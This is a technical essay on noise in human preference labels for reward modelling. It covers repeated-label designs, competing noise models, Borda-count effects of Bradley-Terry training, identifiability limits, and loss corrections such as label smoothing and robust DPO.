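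It is unclear how much of this applies to annotators, who have no gamble to hedge. But Agranov and Ortoleva found similar behavior in a choice about fairness. 24 of 57 students varied their answers when they had to choose three times in a row between an equal division of money and a larger but unequal one. An annotator who sees merit in both responses might likewise choose each of them once.

An annotator can deliberately vary her answers only if she recognizes the repeat, which is a good reason to space the copies and not announce them. Deliberate variation can also show up in the reversal rate. An annotator who gives each response one vote reverses every pair she recognizes, while independent errors at a fixed rate reverse at most half of pairs on average.

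### Close comparisons and hard comparisons

Researchers also disagree about whether people vary their answers because the options are close in value. Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in expected utility, a standard measure of how much a gamble is worth to a person, explained little of the variation once they accounted for whether a question was hard.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (*Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, 2025) argue that this result comes from the choice of questions. The gambles were very close in value in the hard questions and far apart in the easy ones, with nothing in between. Knowing whether a question was hard was therefore almost enough to know the size of the difference.

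A new experiment used 57 pairs of gambles, most of them at intermediate distances. The researchers estimated each person's utilities from 20 pairs and found, in the other 37, that people were less consistent when the options were closer in value. Participants could also state how they would like to mix two gambles, but the mixtures they chose did not match how they divided their repeated choices. This is good evidence that most ordinary inconsistency is not an attempt to carry out a preferred mixture.

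Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do not deny that some people like to randomize. In a later experiment, participants could pay to let a coin flip decide. They did so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. The other 25% paid at least once, close to the 29% in Agranov and Ortoleva's study. Both studies suggest that a minority of people will pay to randomize.

Closeness isn't the only thing that makes people inconsistent. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give the example of phone plans. A plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, because the monthly fees are almost the same. A plan at $32 and $1.60 is harder to compare with either, because the buyer has to weigh a higher fee against cheaper data. In their model, the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value divided by how dissimilar the options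 are:

$$\text{ease of comparison increases with } \frac{|v_A-v_B|}{d(A,B)}$$

In choices about goods, gambles and delayed payments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to answer inconsistently when the tradeoffs were hardest than when they were easiest. How close the options were in value did not fully explain this difference.

The same probably holds for AI responses. Two drafts of one answer that differ by a single fact should be easier to compare than a thorough essay and a friendly summary, even if the better response leads by the same score margin in both pairs. The Bradley-Terry model uses only that margin, so it predicts equally consistent labels for both. Response time would not show whether the margin was small or the responses were hard to compare, since both make annotators slower. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, answers were less stable on choices that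 took longer and felt more difficult, which fits either explanation.

Using score margins can also make the argument circular. A reward model learns a small margin for any query that gets inconsistent labels, whatever caused the inconsistency, so frequent reversals at small margins are weak evidence that near-ties cause reversals. Researchers could avoid this problem by estimating the margin without the repeated labels, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did by using separate pairs of gambles.

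### Errors that never cause a reversal

An annotator who consistently misunderstands the instructions can get every label wrong without reversing any of them. Suppose the instructions ask for the more accurate response, but she thinks they ask for the more polite one. She will choose the more polite response on Monday and again on Thursday. Her labels match her true preferences, so they contain no error in the model's sense.

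Some consistent mistakes contradict the annotator's preference. An annotator who reads the rating scale backwards gives the opposite of the label she means every time, so her reversal rate is zero. The model excludes this case only by assuming an error rate below one half. If 5% of annotators in a group read the scale backwards and nobody made any other mistake, 5% of labels would be wrong, but the estimated error rate would be zero.

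A low reversal rate therefore shows that labels are reliable (the same person gives them again), but not that they measure what the developer wanted. Check items would catch someone reading the scale backwards. Someone confusing accuracy with politeness is harder to catch, because the accurate response is often also polite.

### What other methods collect and assume

Several other methods also try to separate noise from real differences in judgment. A long-established one needs only one answer per session but at least three sessions. Heise (1969), in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation*, used it to separate unreliable measurement of attitudes from real change in them. With three measurements, we can estimate reliability from the correlations between them:

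$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second measurements, and so on. Change accumulates over time, so it lowers *r*₁₃ more than *r*₁₂ or *r*₂₃, while unreliability lowers all three equally. If neighboring measurements correlate at 0.72 and the first and third at 0.648, the reliability is 0.8, and true attitudes correlate at 0.9 from one measurement to the next.

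The same reasoning works for A-or-B labels if the error rate is constant and annotators are equally likely to switch in either direction. Writing *d*₁₂ for the reversal rate between the first two sessions,

$$1-2d_w = \frac{(1-2d_{12})(1-2d_{23})}{1-2d_{13}}$$

In the running example, the reversal rates would be 18% between neighboring sessions and 24.4% between the first and third. The formula then gives a within-session reversal rate of 10%, even though no annotator saw a query twice in one session.

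The method depends on the assumption that each session's preference depends only on the one before. Suppose instead that annotators have a lasting preference plus a mood that is new in every session. All three reversal rates could then be 18%, and the formula would give a within-session rate of 18% and no change in preference. It would count the effects of mood as error, although a replicate within the session would have shown that the mood lasted. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even minor violations of the assumption can bias the results badly, and that estimates can vary widely when attitudes are unstable. In the running example, labeling 1,000 queries in three sessions would estimate the within-session rate with about twice the standard error of 1,000 direct replicate pairs.

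Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, applied Heise's method to repeated film ratings to measure noise in the data that recommender systems use. The method has the same limitation here. If someone rates a comedy lower because she had a bad day, and the effect is gone by the next rating, the method counts the difference as error, just as it would a wrong click.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, avoid having to separate error from change. They define a person's *primary label* as the one she would give most often if she labeled the same item repeatedly over time. They then estimate the probability that a given label differs from it, using repeated questions if a dataset has them and a mathematical approximation if it doesn't. They want to know how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. On a dataset of toxic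 comments, the reported scores for models reached 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After correcting for labels that differ from the primary label, even a classifier that always matched the combined label would score only 0.73.

Primary labels are useful for that purpose, but they don't distinguish slips from temporary changes of mind. If an annotator sincerely prefers A on three days and B on a fourth, her B is a non-primary label even though she meant it. The estimated probability of a non-primary label also depends on when the repeats took place. In the running example, it would be about 5% using repeats within a session and 10% using repeats between sessions. The definition refers to labeling over time, so repeats from a single session would give too low an estimate whenever preferences change between days.

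Another approach is to ask people whether they still agree with their own reasoning. In VariErr, a dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They also explained each label. Two months later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, without being told whose it was.

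Asking an annotator whether she still accepts her old explanation can reveal things that a repeated label cannot, such as a right answer given for a bad reason. But she may accept the explanation and still choose a different label today, because she may find the arguments for both labels sensible. If she rejects it, she may have made an error at the time, worded the explanation badly or changed her mind in the two months since.

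Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used VariErr to test a broader framework that divides labeling error by source into item difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. A further term covers differences in what annotators sincerely believe is correct. The framework has no term for a belief that changes over time, so a change of mind would count as error from passing circumstances.

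Chew and colleagues compare two "trials" for each label, but both are scores of the same original answer, so the data contain no true repeats of a label. In the first trial, a label counts as an error if it differs from the consensus. In the second, that score flips if the annotator later rejected her own explanation and otherwise stays the same. Chew and colleagues interpret the variation between trials as evidence of situational noise, but it shows how often annotators rejected their explanations, not how often they would choose a different label.

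They also found that annotators were less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous items. They take this to mean that people see their choices on such items as coherent even when others disagree. This result may partly follow from how ambiguity is defined. An item counts as ambiguous if annotators accepted explanations for more than one label, so an annotator who rejects her own explanation makes the item less likely to qualify.

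| Method | What it collects | Main assumption | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-and-error design | Two labels per session in at least two sessions | Preferences stay fixed within a session | Fast and slow variation |
| Three-wave method | One answer in each of three sessions | Each preference depends only on the previous one | Lasting change and everything that fades before the next session |
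| Disagreement deconvolution | Labels from many people, ideally with some repeats | Each person has one dominant label per item | How often labels depart from the dominant one |
| Re-judging explanations | A label, a reason and a later verdict on the reason | Rejecting the reason means the label was wrong | Labels whose reasons the annotator no longer accepts |
| Error decomposition on VariErr | The same as above | Two scorings of one label can stand in for repeats | Differences between items and between annotators |

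### Additions that would narrow the possibilities

The most useful addition to the basic design is probably to vary the gap between copies within a session. Suppose errors alone would reverse 6% of pairs, and preferences differ on 1% of queries after five minutes, 4% after twenty and 10% after an hour. Annotators would then reverse about 7%, 10% and 15% of labels at those gaps. With only the twenty-minute gap, a researcher who treated every reversal as an error would estimate an error rate of 5.0% per label, when the true rate is 3.1%. With all three gaps, she could extrapolate the trend toward a gap of zero. She would also need to measure annotators' memory at each gap. Preference fluctuations faster than the shortest gap would still look like errors.

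Confidence reports would help researchers tell near-ties from error, which they can't do from the gaps alone. If an annotator calls A "barely better" and then B "barely better", the responses are probably close for her. If she calls each "much better" in turn, a slip or a real change in preference is more likely. Confidence reports don't separate a near-tie from an absent preference, but researchers could do so by improving one response and showing the pair again, since the improvement should settle only a near-tie.

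Annotators could also have a chance to correct themselves. A confirmation window right after each choice, like the one in the kidney study, catches wrong clicks but few misreadings. Researchers could learn more by showing annotators some of their conflicting labels at the end of the last session and asking whether one was a mistake, both were right at the time, or they had no real preference. Annotators should also see some of their consistent labels, so that seeing a query again does not imply they made a mistake. Their answers would be evidence but not proof, since people may invent a reason for a choice they no longer remember.

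Of these additions, only stated reasons would reveal that an annotator consistently misreads the instructions. If she writes "B is more polite" when the task is about accuracy, a single label is enough to show the problem. Reasons would also help identify judgments constructed on the spot, such as when she praises a reply as balanced on one occasion and criticizes it as evasive on another. But explaining a choice may change it and make it easier to remember, so researchers should ask for reasons on a random subset of queries and check whether reversal rates differ there.

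## What does each noise assumption make a reward model learn?

Developers usually train reward models on one label per comparison, without these checks, so they have to make an assumption about why labels conflict. Depending on that assumption, a reward model trained on the same labels can rank either response A or response B first.

### Four models of a label

In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks response A over response B with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is A's score minus B's. If she labels the same pair twice, her labels differ with probability 2σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which falls from 50% at a tie to 9% at a gap of 3. A reversal is therefore evidence that the two responses have similar scores.

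If the error rate *e* is constant, the annotator picks the better response with probability 1 − *e*, whether it is slightly better or far better. A reversal then means that one of the two labels is wrong, but it is not evidence that the two responses are close in quality.

Many developers would expect some of each. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained reward models on comparisons of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random and otherwise used the Bradley-Terry formula. A random answer favors the wrong clip half the time, so this amounts to reversing 5% of labels:

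$$P(\text{label A}) = (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

The 10% figure was an assumption, not an estimate from repeated labels. The reason for including it was that people make some errors however obvious the choice is. A few slips seem likely, since contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, but 10% would be too high for the easy kidney choices described earlier, where at most 1% of answers departed from a person's usual one.

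The added term limits how much one odd label can affect the scores. In the pure Bradley-Terry model, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so training shrinks the gap to make the label more likely. With the added term, that probability never falls below about 5%, however wide the gap is. The model then treats a reversal as a likely slip when the query is clear, and still as evidence of a near-tie when it is close. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, uses the same combination to simulate human teachers.

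Annotators may also differ in how noisy they are. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to model this. One multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores by a trust parameter for each annotator. The other gives each annotator a constant probability of reporting the label that the Bradley-Terry model would produce, rather than the opposite label. Suppose one annotator has a trust parameter of 0.5 and another reports the Bradley-Terry label 90% of the time. At a gap of 1, the first picks the better response 62% of the time and the second 68%. At a gap of 6, the figures are 95% and 90%. The first annotator's errors become rare as the gap grows, but the second still picks the worse response about 10% of the time even when the gap is very large.

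The error rate can also depend on the query. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, start with a Bradley-Terry label and then reverse it with a probability ε that varies from query to query:

$$P(\text{label A}) = (1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

They predict ε from the length of the responses, how improbable the text is under a language model, and the responses' estimated scores. If annotators often misjudge long, difficult responses, a reversal on a pair of them is weak evidence about the gap.

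Letting the error rate ε vary by query is more realistic than using one rate for everything, but it makes ε much harder to estimate, because an ε that can take any value on each query can explain any labels. Predicting ε from a few features rules out some of the possibilities. However, Xu and colleagues' guarantee for the reward model requires accurate error rates, and their guarantee for the error rates requires an accurate reward model, so neither shows that one label per query is enough to learn both.

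Finally, the annotator's true preference may change between sessions. If she prefers A in a fraction *q* of sessions and makes no errors, she picks A with probability *q*. If her labels from two sessions differ, then her preference has changed and both labels are correct.

### One pair, split 75/25

Suppose one annotator labels the wedding query many times over many sessions and picks A 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model again gives a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding the 5% error rate gives 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05 = 0.75, which raises the gap to ln 3.5, or about 1.25. The table compares all the models, assuming that session-long preferences are drawn independently for each session.

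| Assumption | What the split implies | Reversals within a session | Reversals between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A leads by 1.10 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Constant error | A is better by an unknown amount, and the error rate is 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Bradley-Terry plus 5% errors | A leads by 1.25 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Error rate depends on the query | The gap depends on the error rate for this query | 37.5% | 37.5% |
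| Preferences last for a session | She prefers A in 75% of sessions and B in 25% | 0% | 37.5% |

Within-session replicates can distinguish the last row from the other four, but can't distinguish those four from one another, because they all treat each label as a fresh draw with the same probability. To tell those four apart, researchers would need queries of varying difficulty, like those in the kidney studies. The results of those studies count strongly against a constant error rate on its own.

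Reward models are rarely trained on many labels for the same pair. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward model training with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward model training, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to generalize from similar queries. If a model is trained on 400 comparisons of a warm refusal with a brief one, can't tell the situations apart, and annotators chose the warm refusal in 300 of them, it will learn a reward gap of about 1.10 for all 400, even if the brief refusal was clearly better in some situations.

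Sun and colleagues argue that the size of the gap doesn't matter much, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They assume annotators are more likely to be right when the true gap is wider, but don't require the Bradley-Terry formula. Order is enough when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

It is not enough when the developer uses the scores for reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original language model, as is common in RLHF. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for the best possible result of such training:

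$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the original model's probability of producing response *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a score gap of 1.10 triples the original model's odds of producing A instead of B. Doubling all the scores would leave the ranking unchanged but multiply the original odds by nine. So noise assumptions that lead to the same ranking of responses can still produce language models that behave differently.

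### Three responses

With three responses, the noise assumption can change which one the reward model ranks first. Suppose an annotator ranks them A, B, C in 60% of sessions and B, C, A in the other 40%, and never makes an error. For example, A might be a funny reply that she likes best on most days and finds grating on the rest, while B and C are both serious and B is better written.

Over many sessions, she picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C every time. A developer who sees only these totals might treat the minority labels as errors. That would put A first, because it wins most of its comparisons with both B and C. The ranking A, B, C agrees with more of the labels than any other ranking.

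A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair puts B first. Adding up each response's win rates against the other two gives 1.4 for B, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. With C's score set to zero, the best fit gives B a score of about 1.55 and A a score of about 1.24. This predicts that the annotator picks A over B only 42% of the time, when she actually does so 60% of the time:

| Pair | Actual choice rate | Bradley-Terry fit |
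|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

More labels would not help, because no set of three scores reproduces these rates. If A and B each beat C, the formula ties the gap between A and B to their margins over C. B beats C more often than A does, which pulls B's score above A's. Adding the 5% error rate from Christiano and colleagues reduces B's lead from 0.31 to about 0.27 but does not change the order.

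Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the actual ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the ranking can depend on which comparisons the developer collected. In our example, if more than half of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly, A comes first instead of B.

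Repeating a comparison within a session can show whether the minority labels are errors. The table compares two annotators. The first always ranks the responses A, B, C but makes independent errors, while the second's ranking changes from session to session. To match the choice rates, the first annotator must err on 40% of the comparisons involving A and on none of those between B and C.

| Pattern | Independent errors | Preferences that last for a session |
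|---|---|---|
| Reversals of A-B within a session | 48% | 0% |
| Reversals of A-C within a session | 48% | 0% |
| Both pairs reverse between two sessions | 23% | 48% |
| Only one of the two pairs reverses between two sessions | 50% | 0% |
| Labels in one session form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) | 24% | 0% |

An actual annotator would probably do some of both. If her ranking changed between sessions and she also mislabeled 5% of comparisons, she would reverse 9.5% of labels within a session, still far below 48%.

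The check in the last row of the table needs only three different comparisons from the same session and a record of which labels belong together, so it can be run without replicates. It works only when several comparisons share the same responses. Keeping annotator and session identifiers takes almost no effort, so developers should do it even if they never repeat a query.

If the minority labels are errors, ranking B first is a mistake. If they reflect real changes in preference, the right ranking is less clear, because A is the annotator's favorite in most sessions but B is never worse than second. Choosing between them requires deciding which of a person's preferences should count, which is a separate question from how to fit the data.

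### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count when all pairs are equally common. The Borda count is a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. B wins in our example because its average is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C.

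Training raises a response's score when the response wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it when the response wins less often. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so it has more predicted wins. Ranking responses by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

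A would win a majority vote against either of the others. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to rank one first. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas in RLHF the language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect more data. The theorem also lets every response have its own score, but a neural network has to score new responses using what it learned from others, so its ranking will not match the Borda count exactly.

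Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. They tested its effects by training reward models on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then had the models score a safe response and a harmful one to each of a set of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both kinds of labels, with no information about which was which, did so 25.1% of the time. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so discarding one set of labels would not have been a good solution.

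They also trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for the two combined. Developers can use a low share as a sign of hidden context without collecting repeated labels. But they can't tell from it whether the cause is annotator error or a change of preference, because random errors would also lower the share.

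### From many people to one person at many times

The Borda result applies equally to many people and to one person at many times, because it depends only on how often each set of preferences produces a label. Siththaranjan and colleagues list the annotator's identity, the day of the week and the month of the year as examples of hidden context. In the three-response example, 60 people who always rank the responses A, B, C and 40 who always rank them B, C, A would produce the same choice rates as our one annotator.

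The ranking also remains sensitive to the choice of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people who disagree about two responses. Increasing a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the two ranks higher, even with unlimited labels. They also used answers to 1,519 Pew opinion survey questions to estimate how much each political group liked each option. For 306 of the questions (20%), changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top choice. These calculations show that the problem can arise with preferences estimated from real survey answers, but they don't measure how often it affects real reward models.

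In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of person strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The Borda count puts medium summaries first, although long and short ones have higher average value. The effect is small, since medium summaries win only about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others. The same could happen with one annotator who strongly prefers long summaries at her desk and short ones on her phone, and slightly prefers medium ones the rest of the time.

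In a larger test, the damage was also modest. Shirali and colleagues relabeled a chatbot dataset to simulate three types of people who prefer different response lengths. A standard reward model matched the average of their values in 89.6% of test cases. A model trained on labels that all three types agreed on matched it in 93.9%.

An annotator's mood can change without distorting the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry training still orders responses by average value if hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's value and the noise meets a mild condition. This holds whether the noise lasts a second or a whole session. The three-response example is different because the annotator's mood moves A from first to last but never changes the order of B and C. So replicates can show that a preference lasts, but we also need to know how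 it affects other comparisons before concluding that it distorts the ranking.

Some concerns about voting don't apply to repeated labels from one annotator. Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, but an annotator has no obvious reason to misreport hers in one session to override her own labels from another. Fairness also differs, because a reward model that follows the majority of people may leave the same minority dissatisfied every time, while one that follows the majority of a single person's sessions leaves her dissatisfied only some of the time.

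If a developer recruits annotators who resemble the eventual users, a 60/40 split among them estimates the split among users, but a 60/40 split across one person's sessions may just reflect when the developer collected the labels. Suppose our annotator ranked the responses A, B, C for the first six weeks of a ten-week project, then permanently switched to B, C, A. The labels would show the same 60/40 split as if she had alternated throughout, but by the end of the project she would always rank A last. The developer would need dated labels to detect the switch.

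### What single comparisons can't identify

Single comparisons may not even show whether a response is ever someone's favorite. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B, C in half her sessions and C, B, A in the other half. She picks each response in 50% of its comparisons. She would do the same if she ranked them B, A, C half the time and C, A, B the other half. But B is never her favorite in the first case and is her favorite half the time in the second. Knowing which labels came from the same session would distinguish the two cases.

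Error-free comparisons also don't show how much the annotator cares. In the example with the 60/40 split, suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her in most sessions and 0, 2 and 1 in the rest. B then has the highest average value, at 1.4 compared with 1.2 for A. If A were worth 5 instead of 2 in most sessions, its average would be 3.0, the highest of the three, but she would make exactly the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Replicates wouldn't help in this example, because she would repeat her choice either way, but ratings of how strongly she prefers each response might.

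Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much uncertainty anonymous labels leave about a single query. They assume some annotators may have no preference and pick at random when the interface forces a choice. For a 75/25 split, their formulas imply that anywhere from none to half of the responses could be such forced choices. Any remaining disagreement could be lasting, momentary or a mixture of both.

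Repeated labels identify the lasting part. Write *D*_diff for the probability that labels from two different annotators disagree, and *D*_same for the probability that two labels from one annotator do. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where τ measures how much annotators' lasting tendencies differ. It is the variance of their average labels, with A counted as 1 and B as −1. At a 75/25 split, *D*_diff is 37.5%. If annotators reverse 20% of their own labels, τ is 0.35, a little under half of its maximum of 0.75.

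This result assumes that an annotator's tendency stays the same between her two labels. If the second label comes three weeks later, a change of mind counts as momentary noise. To study changing preferences, researchers could treat each session as a separate annotator and compare repeated labels from the same session with labels from different sessions.

Repeats alone don't show who has no preference, so Saravanan and colleagues propose letting annotators abstain. They simulated three groups of queries with the same choice rates but different right responses: removing noise, personalizing the model or asking for more information. With single labels only, their rule for telling the groups apart did little better than chance. It needed both repeats and abstentions to identify all three reliably. They generated the data from their own assumptions, so this confirms the mathematics but doesn't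 show that annotators behave this way.

Single comparisons can sometimes reveal a mixture if we assume enough about its form. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers a population with two types of people, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. With at least five items, the exact choice rates for all pairs almost always determine both sets of scores and the size of each group. Counting pairs and unknowns suggests why five is the threshold. Five items give ten pairs for nine unknowns (four score gaps for each type and the share of one type), while four items give only six pairs for seven unknowns.

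*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes *generic* identifiability, which allows rare exceptions, from *strict* identifiability, which allows none. The result above is generic, so it is compatible with impossibility proofs, which need only one case where comparisons are misleading. A toy example in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) also recovers two annotators' preferences from labels that don't identify the annotator, but only under the assumption of the right kind of mixture.

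These results are of limited use to developers. A real dataset rarely has accurate choice rates for every pair among five responses to one prompt, and developers don't know in advance whether it reflects exactly two sets of preferences. Even if the method worked, it would not show whether the two sets belonged to different people or to the same people on different days.

Extra information about each label can replace some of these assumptions. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels from the same person, even on different queries, are enough to estimate approximately how much people's score gaps vary. They train a model to predict both labels together, then enter the same query twice, which in effect predicts the result of a replicate. This could avoid a lot of repeated labeling, but it assumes that the person's preferences are the same for both labels, and checking the predictions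 would require actual replicates.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times instead. If choices follow the drift-diffusion model described earlier, one can identify the average preference of an anonymous group from choices and response times together, but not from choices alone. The main result assumes that everyone waits for the same amount of evidence before choosing. Annotators who hurry toward the end of a session would violate this assumption.

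Two labels per session also can't distinguish some mixtures of preferences. Suppose an annotator prefers A in half her sessions and B in the other half, with an error rate of 20%. Her two labels disagree in 32% of sessions. Another annotator firmly prefers A in 18% of sessions and B in 18%, and picks at random in the remaining 64%. Her labels also disagree in 32% of sessions. Adding a third copy of the comparison doesn't help, because both annotators would give three identical labels in 52% of sessions. With four copies, the first would give identical labels in 41% of sessions and the second in 44%, so telling them apart this way would take thousands of sessions. A "no preference" option could distinguish them in far fewer sessions, if annotators use it honestly.

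## How does label error affect training, and can measured error rates correct it?

Researchers have corrupted preference data on purpose to see how wrong labels affect training, and have designed training methods that allow for errors. Most of these methods need an error rate, which their designers assume, tune or infer from single labels. None of the designers measures it by asking the same annotator to judge the same comparison twice.

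### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated human annotators with 13 combinations of AI models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. They wanted to reproduce over-optimization, in which quality first improves and then declines as a developer generates more responses and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. The decline occurs because selection increasingly favors responses that the reward model overrates.

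The flipped labels caused most of the over-optimization in the simulation. Without them, quality kept rising with the number of responses, whether the labels came from one simulated annotator or all 13. Adding flips to either set of labels produced the decline.

Dubois and colleagues flipped 25% of labels at random to imitate inconsistency within each annotator. They tried rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose the lowest one that caused over-optimization, rather than measuring a rate from repeated labels. An error rate of 25% would make annotators reverse 37.5% of their labels within a session, whereas participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed at most 32% after three days. Even the 17.5% rate, which did not cause over-optimization, would make annotators reverse 29%. The experiment shows that random errors can cause over-optimization, but not that annotators make enough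 errors to cause it.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied the noise more systematically. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and corrupted its choices in three ways:

- *Random noise* flips every label with the same probability.
- *Stochastic noise* draws labels from a Bradley-Terry model, so most errors fall on close pairs.
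- *Gaussian noise* adds a random amount to each response's score before comparing them.

They then trained a small language model on summaries and on chatbot responses, and measured how often its outputs beat those of the original model. When less than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At equal noise rates, the three kinds of noise reduced the win rate by similar amounts. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong.

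Later papers often quote only the steepest part of this result. Xu and colleagues, for example, cite a 30% loss of performance for a 10% increase in flipped labels, without mentioning that this drop occurs only when nearly half the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues also say that 20% to 40% of preference labels are typically noisy, but they define noise as disagreement with a ground truth such as expert judgment. An annotator who consistently disagrees with an expert would count as noisy even if they always gave the same answer to the same comparison.

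Label errors do increasing damage as they become more common, because each one cancels a correct label. If the true preference is A and the error rate is *e*, the share of A labels exceeds the share of B labels by 1 − 2*e*. Raising the error rate from zero to 10% reduces this margin by a fifth, from 100% to 80%, but raising it from 40% to 50% eliminates the remaining 20%.

Neither experiment simulated changing preferences. Gao and colleagues corrupted each label independently given its pair of responses, whereas a change of preference could affect many related labels in one session and none in the next.

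### Smoothing the labels

Most of the corrections below were developed for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparison labels, without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the new model's probability of producing the response and π_ref is the original model's. The losses have the same form as in reward model training, so the corrections apply to reward model training too.

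With Δ as A's lead in score, the ordinary Bradley-Terry losses for the two possible labels are

$$\ell_A = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \ell_B = -\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Each is small when the model gives that label a high probability. Write ε for the error rate the developer assumes, as distinct from the true rate *e*. When the annotator picks A, label smoothing replaces ℓ_A with

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A + \varepsilon\,\ell_B$$

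If the assumed error rate ε is 10%, training treats every A label as 90% A and 10% B. The loss on a single A label is then lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln 9, about 2.2. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a large network can memorize a wrong label and give it a very high probability.

Smoothing limits the harm from label errors but does not correct them. Suppose annotators truly prefer A 90% of the time and make errors on 10% of labels, so 82% of labels favor A. An ordinary model learns a preference of 82% for A. With smoothing, it learns about 76%, which is further from the true 90%.

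### An unbiased loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, suppose the correct label is A. The dataset contains A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell_A-\varepsilon\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell_B-\varepsilon\ell_A}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell_A$$

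The ℓ_B terms cancel, leaving the loss for the correct label. In the example above, the model would learn the true rate, (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 90%.

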